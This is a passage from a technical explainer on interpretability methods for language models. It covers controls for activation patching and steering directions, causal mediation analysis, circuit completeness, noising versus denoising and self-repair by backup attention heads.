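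Transport evidence comes from activation patching, here from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh measured how far this moved the model's next-word probabilities, on a scale where 1 is the change from actually switching the cue to X′. Activations from a run with the original cue moved them by 0.194, which looks like a sizeable effect. Activations from a run with the cue for X′ moved them by 0.189. The two numbers separate into a part that any patch would produce and a part that depends on the cue:

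generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Nearly all of the effect was generic, and Eftekharizadeh traced it to a mismatch in token positions between the runs. Once the mismatch was corrected, the difference between the two sources was −0.002 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022).

For the last kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that capture which option the expert named. These accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the relevant activations on questions outside the fitting data. One intervention removed the direction. The other, called interchange, replaced the part of the activation along the direction with its value from the run in which the expert favoured X′. Each real direction had two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match how activations vary at that point in the network, which is a stricter control than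 an ordinary random direction. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and repeated the fitting procedure.

Removal had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.0028 on the same scale. The geometry-matched random directions had slightly negative effects, and the real direction had a clearly larger effect than they did in all three repetitions. The result would have counted as a success if that had been the only control, but the scrambled directions had effects of 0.0017 to 0.0022, or 61% to 76% of the real one. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a control must reproduce reliably less than half of the effect, so the result failed.

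Two things limit what we can conclude from this result. The effect was tiny, about 0.3% of the effect of switching the cue, and a control that reproduces most of a tiny effect may not reproduce most of a large one. The real direction also kept a small advantage over the scrambled ones, of 0.0007 to 0.0011, and the interval excluded zero in two of the three repetitions, so a different threshold could have led to a different conclusion. Still, the experiment shows that a control using a geometry-matched random direction can miss a problem that scrambled labels reveal.

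| Model | Rise in wrong answers from the cue | Variation recovered | Clearest effect of the recovered direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68 points | 94% | None detected | Nothing for a control to reproduce |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 points | 97% | Interchange, 0.0001 | Failed, with an effect close to zero |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 points | 95% | Removal, 0.0028 | Failed against scrambled labels |
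| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 points | 94% | Interchange, 0.0005 | Passed, with unequal edits |

The cue influenced answers less than half as much in Llama-3.2-1B as in the 3B model, but the direction was just as easy to recover.

The rule that follows is to count only the excess over a control built by the same procedure without the variable's identity:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control intervention

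The control for a direction is a direction refitted on shuffled labels, and the control for a patch is a patch from a run where the variable has a different value. Jalal-Kamali's experiment used shuffled labels to test the probe but not the interventions. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels would show how much of the fall from 44 questions to 14 comes from the removal procedure itself.

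### Can a scrambled control be too strict?

*SteerCheck* (2026) warns that a scrambled direction can stay aligned with the real one. Suppose the real direction is an average over n pairs of prompts, and write the difference within each pair as m + e, where m is the part that all pairs share and e is peculiar to the pair. To scramble the labels, the experimenter flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

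scrambled average = m × (average of the signs) + (average of the sign-flipped e)

With more pairs, both terms shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√n, so their ratio does not shrink. When the experimenter rescales the result to the length of the real direction, this also enlarges whatever remains of m, so a larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

The remainder can point along m or against it. Over many scrambles, the two cases tend to cancel in an addition test but not in a removal test, because projecting out a direction is the same as projecting out its opposite. So a scrambled control for removal can contain some of the real signal. Eftekharizadeh scrambled option labels instead of signs, but if a similar remainder was left, the figure of 61% to 76% overstates how much of the effect came from the procedure alone.

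Real effects can still pass tests against control directions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The fitted directions clearly outperformed random directions of the same length and directions fitted to shuffled labels. They also outperformed directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. Using several random directions and several shuffled-label directions, and reporting the two sets separately, gives a better comparison than using either kind alone.

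### How large was the edit?

Even a well-chosen control can make a much smaller change to the activations than the real intervention does. Researchers usually scale directions to length 1, but this does not equalise the edits. If h is the activation and v a direction of length 1, then

size of a removal = |h · v|

size of an interchange = |h′ · v − h · v|

where h′ is the activation from the other run. For an activation of (6, 1), removing the direction (1, 0) changes it by 6 and removing (0, 1) changes it by 1, although both directions have length 1.

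This matters for the one result that passed, which was in Llama-3.2-1B. Interchange along the real direction had an effect of 0.00047. The scrambled controls reproduced 16% to 23% of it and the random ones 1% to 4%, well under the 50% limit in all three repetitions. But Eftekharizadeh found that edits along the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as edits along the scrambled directions and twelve times as much as edits along the random ones. If effects grew in proportion to the size of the edit, edits of equal size would raise the scrambled controls' share to somewhere between 40% and 65%, which could put it over the limit. Eftekharizadeh recorded the pass under the rule fixed beforehand and reported the imbalance with it, without rescaling anything.

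This kind of imbalance is hard to avoid with interchange. The real direction is fitted to the difference between runs with different cues, so swapping its value between two such runs makes a large change. The value along a direction that does not capture the cue will usually differ less between them. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled removals were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so a difference in edit size does not explain the failure there.

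There could be another reason for the pass. The answer stayed at X, so switching the cue to X′ also changed the expert from agreeing with the answer to disagreeing with it. The explanation might depend on that disagreement rather than on which option the expert named.

The same check would help with Jalal-Kamali's random control. A typical activation at layer 40 had a length of about 12, and a random direction in 8,192 dimensions accounts on average for 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length. Removing it would change the activation by roughly 12/√8,192, or 0.13. The fitted direction probably accounted for a larger share, so removing it was probably a larger edit. The changed wording shows that the random edits had some effect, but it doesn't show that they were as large as the edits that removed the fitted direction.

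When adding a signal, the experimenter sets the size of the edit directly, but a vector of the same length can be large relative to the activations in one layer and small in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. Jalal-Kamali's strongest edit has a ratio of about 1 on a similar measure that uses the median length.

### Why a failed control does not show absence

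When an effect does not exceed its control, the result shows only that one intervention, at one place and strength, gave no evidence on one output measure that the cue is used. Eftekharizadeh describes such results as "not established". The explanation might still depend on the cue through a different direction, through several token positions at once or in a form that no single direction captures. In the low-threshold model, removing *a* changes no response even though *a* contributes to every refusal.

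The choice of layer is a reason for caution. Eftekharizadeh picked the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, to avoid the suspicion of having searched for one where the intervention happened to work. This selected layers 2 and 3, close to the input, where the activations still largely reflect the words of the prompt. Later layers might use the cue in a form that these interventions did not affect.

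The measure of the output can also be too coarse. Eftekharizadeh had the models write out their explanations under each intervention, always choosing the most probable next word. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 99% of the comparisons showed a change of exactly zero. An edit that shifts the probabilities without changing which word is most probable leaves the text identical, so these zeros are weak evidence that the edit had no effect.

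A null result that is precise enough can limit how large an effect the tested components might have. After the correction for token positions, the interval for the cue-specific part of the transport effect ran from −0.020 to 0.011. Patching those components is therefore unlikely to reproduce more than about 2% of the effect of switching the cue, at least in Qwen3-1.7B on the 40 questions tested. Other components could still carry more of the effect, because the test didn't measure them.

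## When does a component carry all of an effect, and when only part?

Saying that a set of components reproduces at most 2% of an effect assumes that an effect can be divided between routes. Statisticians worked out how to divide effects for medicine and psychology long before anyone applied the method to neural networks. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself help or hinder their recovery. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that carries some or all of a cause's effect on an outcome. A doctor may want to know how much of the recovery comes from the drug itself and how much from the extra aspirin.

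### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be 0 at baseline (no drug) and 1 under treatment, and let M(x) be the value that the mediator takes when the treatment is x. Write Y(x, m) for the outcome when the treatment is x and the mediator has the value m. Then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The total effect is the change in the outcome when patients take the drug and everything else, including their aspirin use, responds as it normally would. The direct effect is the change when they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the part of the total effect that disappears when treated patients go back to that amount of aspirin. The direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total because Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with the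 drug and that amount of aspirin, appears in both with opposite signs.

Suppose a network outputs 0 on a baseline input and 4 on a treatment input. When the experimenter keeps the treatment input but resets the mediator to its baseline value, the network outputs 1.

direct effect = 1 − 0 = 1

natural indirect effect = 4 − 1 = 3

share through the mediator = 3 / 4 = 75%

These numbers fit the rule output = x + 3m, where m is 0 on the baseline input and 1 on the treatment input.

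An experimenter could also leave the input at baseline and give only the mediator its treatment value:

pure indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Under the same rule, this is also 3. The two indirect effects agree here because the contributions of x and m simply add, but they can differ when the routes interact. The names often cause confusion. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, while *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the drop under treatment, so that its direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect even when the routes interact. Two published indirect effects are comparable only if both papers computed the same difference.

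In medicine, the hard quantity to measure is Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a treated patient who takes the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken untreated. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the drug alone cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. In a network, the experimenter can measure Y(1, M(0)) with activation patching, by running the treatment input with the mediator's baseline activation patched in.

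### Where "full" and "partial" come from

The labels come from a 1986 article by Baron and Kenny, which gave psychologists a standard procedure for testing mediation. By September 2009, 12,688 journal articles had cited it, according to Zhao, Lynch and Chen (2010), in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny*. The procedure fits straight-line relationships to the data. Leaving out the constants, they are

mediator = a × cause + noise

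outcome = b × mediator + d × cause + noise

The indirect effect is a × b, the direct effect is d, and the total is their sum. In the worked example, a = 1, b = 3 and d = 1.

Baron and Kenny required that the cause predict the mediator and that the mediator predict the outcome. They also required that a previously significant relationship between cause and outcome stop being significant once the mediator is added to the equation. They considered the evidence for mediation strongest when the direct effect, d, is zero, and called this full mediation. They used "partial mediation" for cases with both an indirect and a direct effect.

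In practice, researchers report full mediation when d is not statistically significant, which does not mean that d is zero. If a study estimates d at 1 with a standard error of 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The researchers therefore report full mediation, even though a quarter of the estimated effect bypasses the mediator. With four times as many participants, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 and the ratio would rise to 2.5, so they would report partial mediation from the same estimates.

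Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, confirmed this pattern in simulations, where the proportion of mediation effects that qualified as full fell as the samples grew. They also describe an experiment in which people listed either two or ten positive thoughts about an issue. Those who listed ten had less favourable attitudes, apparently because the difficulty made them less confident in their thoughts. Confidence counted as a full mediator because the remaining direct effect was not significant (p = 0.36). But that direct effect was −0.47, about 40% of the total effect of −1.18. The researchers then found a second mediator. People asked for ten positive thoughts also had more negative ones, which made their attitudes less favourable.

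Routes with opposite effects cause a different problem. Zhao and colleagues give the example of making condoms more available, which protects people physically but may also lead them to take more risks. If the indirect effect on disease, through risk-taking, were +3 and the direct effect −3, the total would be zero, and a researcher following Baron and Kenny would conclude that there was nothing to mediate. If the direct effect were −2.9, the total would be 0.1 and the share through the mediator 3 / 0.1, or 3,000%. If it were −3.1, the share would be −3,000%. When the total effect is small, a small change in either effect can greatly change the share, so the effects in their original units are more informative.

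Zhao and colleagues recommend judging mediation by the size of the indirect effect. They see a "silver lining" in partial mediation, because the sign of the direct effect gives a clue to any mediator the study missed. For example, a review found that two-thirds of the effect of relationship marketing (efforts to build lasting ties with customers) on business outcomes did not pass through trust or commitment. This direct effect was positive, so researchers looked for another mediator with a positive effect and found customer gratitude.

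There is still a case for the labels. Rucker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers care whether anything is left to explain, and that the labels seem to address this. They can also describe hypotheses instead of results. *A Tale of Two Methods* (James, Mulaik and Brett, 2006) compared Baron and Kenny's procedure with structural equation modelling, which fits the equations of a proposed causal diagram to data. The two methods were essentially the same for a hypothesis of partial mediation but differed in how they tested complete mediation.

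A theory that a cause acts only through one mediator predicts no direct effect, so any clear direct effect refutes it. That makes the hypothesis worth stating, but a non-significant direct effect is poor evidence for it. In the study with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, which includes both zero and direct effects more than half the size of the total. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would support the theory, because it would rule out any direct effect larger than 2.5% of the total.

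### Mediators inside a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's prediction. They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models of several sizes. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They express the total effect as a proportional change:

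total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

One experiment measured a neuron's role by keeping the word "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the value it has for "man". The resulting change in the model's output is the neuron's pure indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, the experiment changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

One study tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". It compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer, and then changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144 at once.

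Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so a set of ten can match the effect of all 144 by leaving out both heads that add to it and heads that oppose it. The 144 heads together still don't carry the whole effect. In every model but the smallest, the heads carried more than half, and the rest reached the output by other routes. For instance, the vector for "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions.

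Measuring components one at a time can also underestimate their combined effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. The second figure equals the total effect by definition, since changing every neuron at the word "nurse" to its value for "man" has the same result as changing the word.

### Why a head is usually partial and a whole layer always full

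The structure of a transformer makes it unlikely that one component will carry all of an effect. Because the residual stream is a running sum, resetting one head to its baseline output directly changes only one term. The initial vector and the outputs of the other components still differ between baseline and treatment, and later layers can read the difference from them. Later heads may also compensate for the reset, as some did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. A single head fully mediates an effect only if the relevant information has no other path to the output.

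The complete state of the residual stream after a given layer, at all token positions, is always a full mediator. Later layers receive no other input, so resetting the whole state to its baseline value returns the output exactly to baseline and leaves a direct effect of zero. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any behaviour and any layer, even in a network with random weights, and requires no experiment to establish.

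Full mediation is informative only when the mediator is a small part of what could have carried the effect. If one direction among thousands carries nearly all of the effect, this narrows down where to look, but researchers would still need to find out what the model computes with that direction.

### Does the explanation leave anything out?

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let N be the whole network and C the circuit. For any set of components K, let F(K) be the average logit difference when the components in K work normally and the experimenter replaces the outputs of all others with averages.

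- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(N).
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(N without K).
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the other circuit components such that removing v as well as K clearly changes F.

Faithfulness resembles a pure indirect effect for a whole set of components, because the circuit processes the real input while everything else stays at a reference value. Completeness is harder to satisfy, as the low-threshold refusal model from the previous section illustrates. That model refused whenever its score, 10a + 10b − 5, was positive. Suppose a researcher proposes that the circuit is a alone, and measures refusal of harmful requests rather than a logit difference.

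| Also removed | Proposed circuit (a only) | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +5, refuses | +15, refuses |
| a | −5, answers | +5, refuses |

The proposed circuit is faithful, since it refuses the same harmful requests as the whole model. But it is incomplete, because the model still refuses after a is removed and the circuit does not. A circuit containing both a and b is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing b alone changes no response. Once K = {a} has been removed, removing b as well ends the refusals, so b belongs in the circuit. A third signal that the score ignored would not belong, because removing it would make no difference whatever else the researcher removed.

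By these criteria, the Mary and John circuit is fairly faithful but incomplete. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. One subset that fails the test is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete, but even if every sampled subset passes, an untested one could still fail.

All three criteria concern which components belong in a circuit. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests claims about what each component computes. The researcher first states which features of the input each component responds to and which parts of the network don't matter. The procedure then swaps activations wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference:

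1. For a component that supposedly does not matter, it inserts an activation from a randomly chosen input.
2. For a component that supposedly computes a feature, it inserts an activation from another input with the same value of that feature.
3. It applies the same rule to the components that feed into that one, working back towards the input.

If performance falls when activations are swapped for ones the hypothesis treats as equivalent, the hypothesis has left out something the model uses. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the heads active at the second "John" encode only that a name has occurred before, and where. Replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions should then leave the logit difference unchanged. If it falls, the heads also carry information about the name itself.

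A hypothesis can pass this test without explaining much. The hypothesis that the whole network computes the output from the whole input permits only swaps between identical inputs, so performance stays the same, which is the same problem as with the full layer. A hypothesis can also pass because errors cancel, for instance when it omits one component that supports the behaviour and another that opposes it. High recovered performance is impressive only if the hypothesis allows many swaps, and it is worth checking on individual inputs as well as on average.

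### One direction and many places

Two papers from November 2026 show that results depend heavily on where the experimenter intervenes. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studies how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to another about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and measured the total effect as the difference between the runs in the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second question. The experiment covered 22 models and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions.

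For each model, Armstrong subtracted the activation at the answer token after "No" from the activation after "Yes" and averaged the differences over many questions to get one shared direction. In the main test, Armstrong replaced the activations' component along this direction with an average value, at every token position and across a band of layers. This left an average of 0.06 of the effect in the 19 instruction-tuned models, and at most 0.15 in any of them. Removing a random direction left an average of 1.00. But removing the shared direction only at the answer token in a single layer left between 0.16 and 0.88 of the effect, depending on the model.

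These results are compatible because the information moves between tokens as it passes through the network. Before the first layer, the answer token's vector has to carry the entire effect, since the two conversations differ only in that token. Swapping this vector reproduced between 0.996 and 1.011 of the effect, which confirmed that the code worked but was not evidence about the mechanism. Attention heads then copy the information to later tokens. In the Qwen models, the answer token still carried almost all of the effect until 35% to 65% of the way through the network, after which its share dropped steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the decline began earlier and was more gradual. The same token can be a full mediator at one layer and a minor one at another. Removing the direction from the answer token at a given layer affects only the information that attention heads have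 not yet copied to later tokens.

The broad removal also acts on the tokens of the second question, so it could reduce the effect by interfering with yes/no answers in general. Armstrong checked this by asking each question on its own. In 14 of the 19 models, 91% to 98% of the answers stayed on the same side of yes/no under the removal, which makes general interference an unlikely explanation for most of the result. In the other five, only 30% to 83% did. For Qwen3-0.6B, where the figure was 30%, the small remaining effect is much weaker evidence that the direction specifically carries the influence of the earlier answer.

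Armstrong also measured the share of the effect that passed through the ten highest-ranked attention heads. This share was 0.40 and 0.28 in the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and between 1.06 and 1.44 in the three smallest instruction-tuned models. A share above 1 means that other routes oppose the effect, as in the condom example, and removing these ten heads did leave a small effect in the opposite direction.

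### A head with no identified relay

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components that pass on one head's contribution. The model, AION-1, can estimate a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates the galaxy's distance. Its estimates accounted for 86.9% of the variation in redshift (R² = 0.869) when it used only brightness measurements, and 93.1% when it also used images.

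Most of the improvement from images depended on Head 3 in the first of the model's 12 layers. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, setting the head's output to zero lowered R² from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 the model achieved without images. When Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the outputs of the other 11 heads in that layer with averages, R² over all galaxies was 0.928, almost the same as with every head working. Within its layer, Head 3 is close to a full mediator of the benefit from images.

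Zhang and colleagues then tested whether four later heads relayed Head 3's effect. They removed Head 3's output while freezing the four heads at their values from the intact model, so the removal could not affect the model's output through them.

share relayed = 1 − (loss of R² with the heads frozen) / (loss of R² without freezing)

If the four heads relayed everything, freezing them would prevent the whole loss, and the share prevented would be 1. In the dustiest fifth, the share was 0.030 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.064). Freezing four control heads, chosen because they seemed to matter little, made the loss slightly worse, giving a share of −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032). Because freezing heads that are not plausible relays also shifts the result by a few percent, a share of 0.030 is too small to identify the four candidates as important.

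Armstrong reports the share of the effect that remains, and Zhang and colleagues report the share that the frozen heads carry. Subtracting Armstrong's figures from 1 puts both sets on the same scale.

| Mediator tested | Share carried | Share carried by control |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong: one direction, all positions, band of layers | 0.94 on average | 0.00 on average |
| Armstrong: same direction, answer token, one layer | 0.12 to 0.84 | Not reported |
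| Zhang and colleagues: four later heads | 0.030 | −0.041 |

The candidate and control figures for the astronomy model are similar in size but have opposite signs, so the candidates may have slightly more effect than the controls. But subtracting the control figure from the candidate figure gives only 0.071, which is too small for the four heads to be the main route.

A second test by Zhang and colleagues gave a consistent result. They removed Head 3's output from the input of one later head while leaving it in place for all the others. Across the whole test set, doing this for any one of the four candidate heads reproduced at most 7% of the damage from removing Head 3 altogether. It changed the receiving heads' outputs by 79% to 105% of their usual size, but most of that change did not affect the redshift estimate.

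The effect may instead pass through the MLPs, through many heads that each contribute a little, or directly along the residual stream. What Head 3 computes is also unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it measures dust, corrects for dust in the Milky Way, tracks a known feature of galaxy spectra, maps colour and brightness across the image, or resolves mismatches between the image and the brightness measurements. Removing the head eliminates most of the benefit from images, but none of these explanations accounted for its behaviour.

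## Why do measured shares of an effect disagree?

The natural indirect effect and the pure indirect effect both measure how much of an effect a component carries. Interpretability researchers call the first noising, because it corrupts one component in an otherwise normal treatment run. They call the second denoising, because it restores one component in a baseline run. In real transformers the two often disagree, and sometimes a component looks essential on one measure and useless or harmful on the other.

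### One component, two shares

Suppose that a network gives these outputs:

| Input | Mediator | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline value | 0 |
| Treatment | Treatment value | 4 |
| Treatment | Baseline value | 3 |
| Baseline | Treatment value | 2.5 |

The total effect is 4, and the two procedures divide it differently:

natural indirect effect = 4 − 3 = 1, or 25% of the total

pure indirect effect = 2.5 − 0 = 2.5, or 62.5% of the total

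Both measurements are correct. The mediator adds 2.5 while the rest of the network processes the baseline input, but only 1 while the rest processes the treatment input. The difference, 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, is the interaction effect. In the notation used earlier, where Y(x, m) is the output for input x and mediator value m,

interaction effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The first bracket is the natural indirect effect and the second is the pure one, so

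natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this equation for transformers and show that the total effect has three parts:

total effect = pure indirect effect + direct effect + interaction effect

4 = 2.5 + 3 − 1.5

The mediator's share includes the interaction under noising but not under denoising. The interaction arises only when both routes change, so we cannot determine by arithmetic which share is right. The term "natural indirect effect" doesn't identify the right one either, because the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the noising result, while Pearl uses it for the denoising result.

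The two refusal models from earlier are extreme cases. Suppose a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0. With the low threshold, signal *a* fails the removal test but passes the addition test, so its natural indirect effect is 0, its pure indirect effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. With the high threshold, the natural indirect effect is 1, the pure indirect effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. If the experimenter records the score instead of the response, *a* adds 10 points in each test, and the interaction is zero in both models. Whether two signals interact can therefore depend on which output the experimenter measures.

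### When do the two measures agree?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for every attention head in several language models, on five tasks, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
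| Mary and John | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names instead | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names instead | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Start year changed to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Later year | Start year changed to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The second and third rows of the table use the same model and task, so the change in comparison prompt alone accounts for the fall from 0.919 to 0.509.

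The reason lies in how a transformer combines its parts. A component adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers apply some function to the sum. If that function is a straight line over the range in question, the component's contribution changes the output by the same amount whatever else is in the stream. If the function curves, the change depends on the rest of the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction effect:

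|interaction effect| ≤ |ΔM| × |ΔB| × maximum curvature

Here ΔM is how much the change of input shifts the component's output, ΔB is how much it shifts everything that bypasses the component, and the curvature is the size of the function's second derivative. For example, the function z² has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. Starting from z = 0, suppose the component adds 1 and the rest adds 2. The component then raises the function by 3² − 2² = 5 when the rest is present and by 1² − 0² = 1 when it is absent. The interaction is the difference, 4, which equals ΔM × ΔB × curvature, or 1 × 2 × 2.

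Activations usually differ only a little between two prompts that differ in one word, which keeps the limit low. This explains why Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that the two indirect effects of attention heads were nearly equal when the prompts differed only in "she" and "he". Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads in steps from their values on one prompt to their values on another, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

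Nearly identical prompts are not always the best choice. When the two names swap places, both sentences still contain a repeated name, so patching between them cannot reveal the heads that detect repetition. The two measures agree on these prompts, but ranking heads by noising leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, outside the top 26. With three unrelated names, noising ranks one of those induction heads second.

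This disagreement tends not to appear in the networks that researchers use to test their methods. Some of these networks come from Tracr, which compiles a human-written procedure into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The compiled network stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so contributions mostly add. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs from one benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. A method for finding circuits could therefore score perfectly on these programs with either measure and still give contradictory results on GPT-2, depending on which measure it used.

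### Backup heads and self-repair

The first well-known sign of trouble came from the Mary and John circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference barely fell. They then looked for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the logits, and labelled the top eight "backup name mover heads". Before the knockout, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to Mary and John and copied both, and two mainly copied John. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

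Compensation does not require dropout, since McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was how much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The other was how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

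Replacing a layer's output should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers also lose their normal input. For most layers and prompts, it lowered the logit by less. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In a removal test, a middle layer that directly adds 1 point to the answer's logit would therefore appear to add about 0.3.

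McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy network in which a later part adds nothing while an earlier part has its normal value, and supplies the full amount otherwise. If the normal output is 1 under treatment and 0 at baseline, removing the earlier part under treatment leaves the output at 1, and adding its signal at baseline raises the output to 1. The natural indirect effect is 0, the pure one is 1 and the interaction is −1, as for signal *a* in the low-threshold refusal model. In that model, however, signal *b* is always present and always sufficient. A negative interaction therefore does not show whether a backup switched on or a second signal was active all along. To tell which, an experimenter has to record what the other components output before and after the removal, as McGrath and colleagues did.

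In GPT-2 small, the two measures give very different results for the Mary and John circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect in units of the logit difference across 1,000 pairs of sentences, using three unrelated names as the baseline.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
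| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.6, a name mover, ranks second of 144 by denoising and 142nd by noising. Removing heads one at a time would therefore make it look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. Ranking by denoising instead undervalues the heads that detect the repeated name or help others to do so. Eight of the circuit's nine such heads fall outside the top 26. Because the baseline sentence contains neither Mary nor John, a signal about which name to avoid has nothing to act on, while a name mover's output already contains "Mary" and raises that name's score by itself.

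These figures are averages, and the effects vary widely between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect is larger than its mean.

Interaction explains why the backup heads were hard to find, but only part of how they work. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, which suggests that they become more important when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by removing the three name movers and remeasuring the other heads. For three of the four, removal changed the natural indirect effect by less than 0.02. Their contribution must depend on something else in the network, which can't be identified from a single head's interaction with everything around it.

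Other heads did respond. The effect of head 10.2, one of the two that copy both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2, a backup that normally favours John, went from −0.36 to 0.24. The largest change was in head 10.7, which went from −1.25 to 0.27. It is not a backup head, and it normally writes against whatever name it attends to. So much of the apparent repair is opposition that disappears when the signal it opposes is removed. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that most of the compensating heads they could test were already counteracting the signal in the intact model. It also fits the result in the larger model, where late MLP layers accounted for almost all of the response when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of 32.

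### Why single effects do not predict joint ones

Researchers usually measure components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a set. But removing several components together brings in further interactions, this time among the components themselves. For two components A and B,

drop from removing both = drop from A + drop from B + cross-interaction

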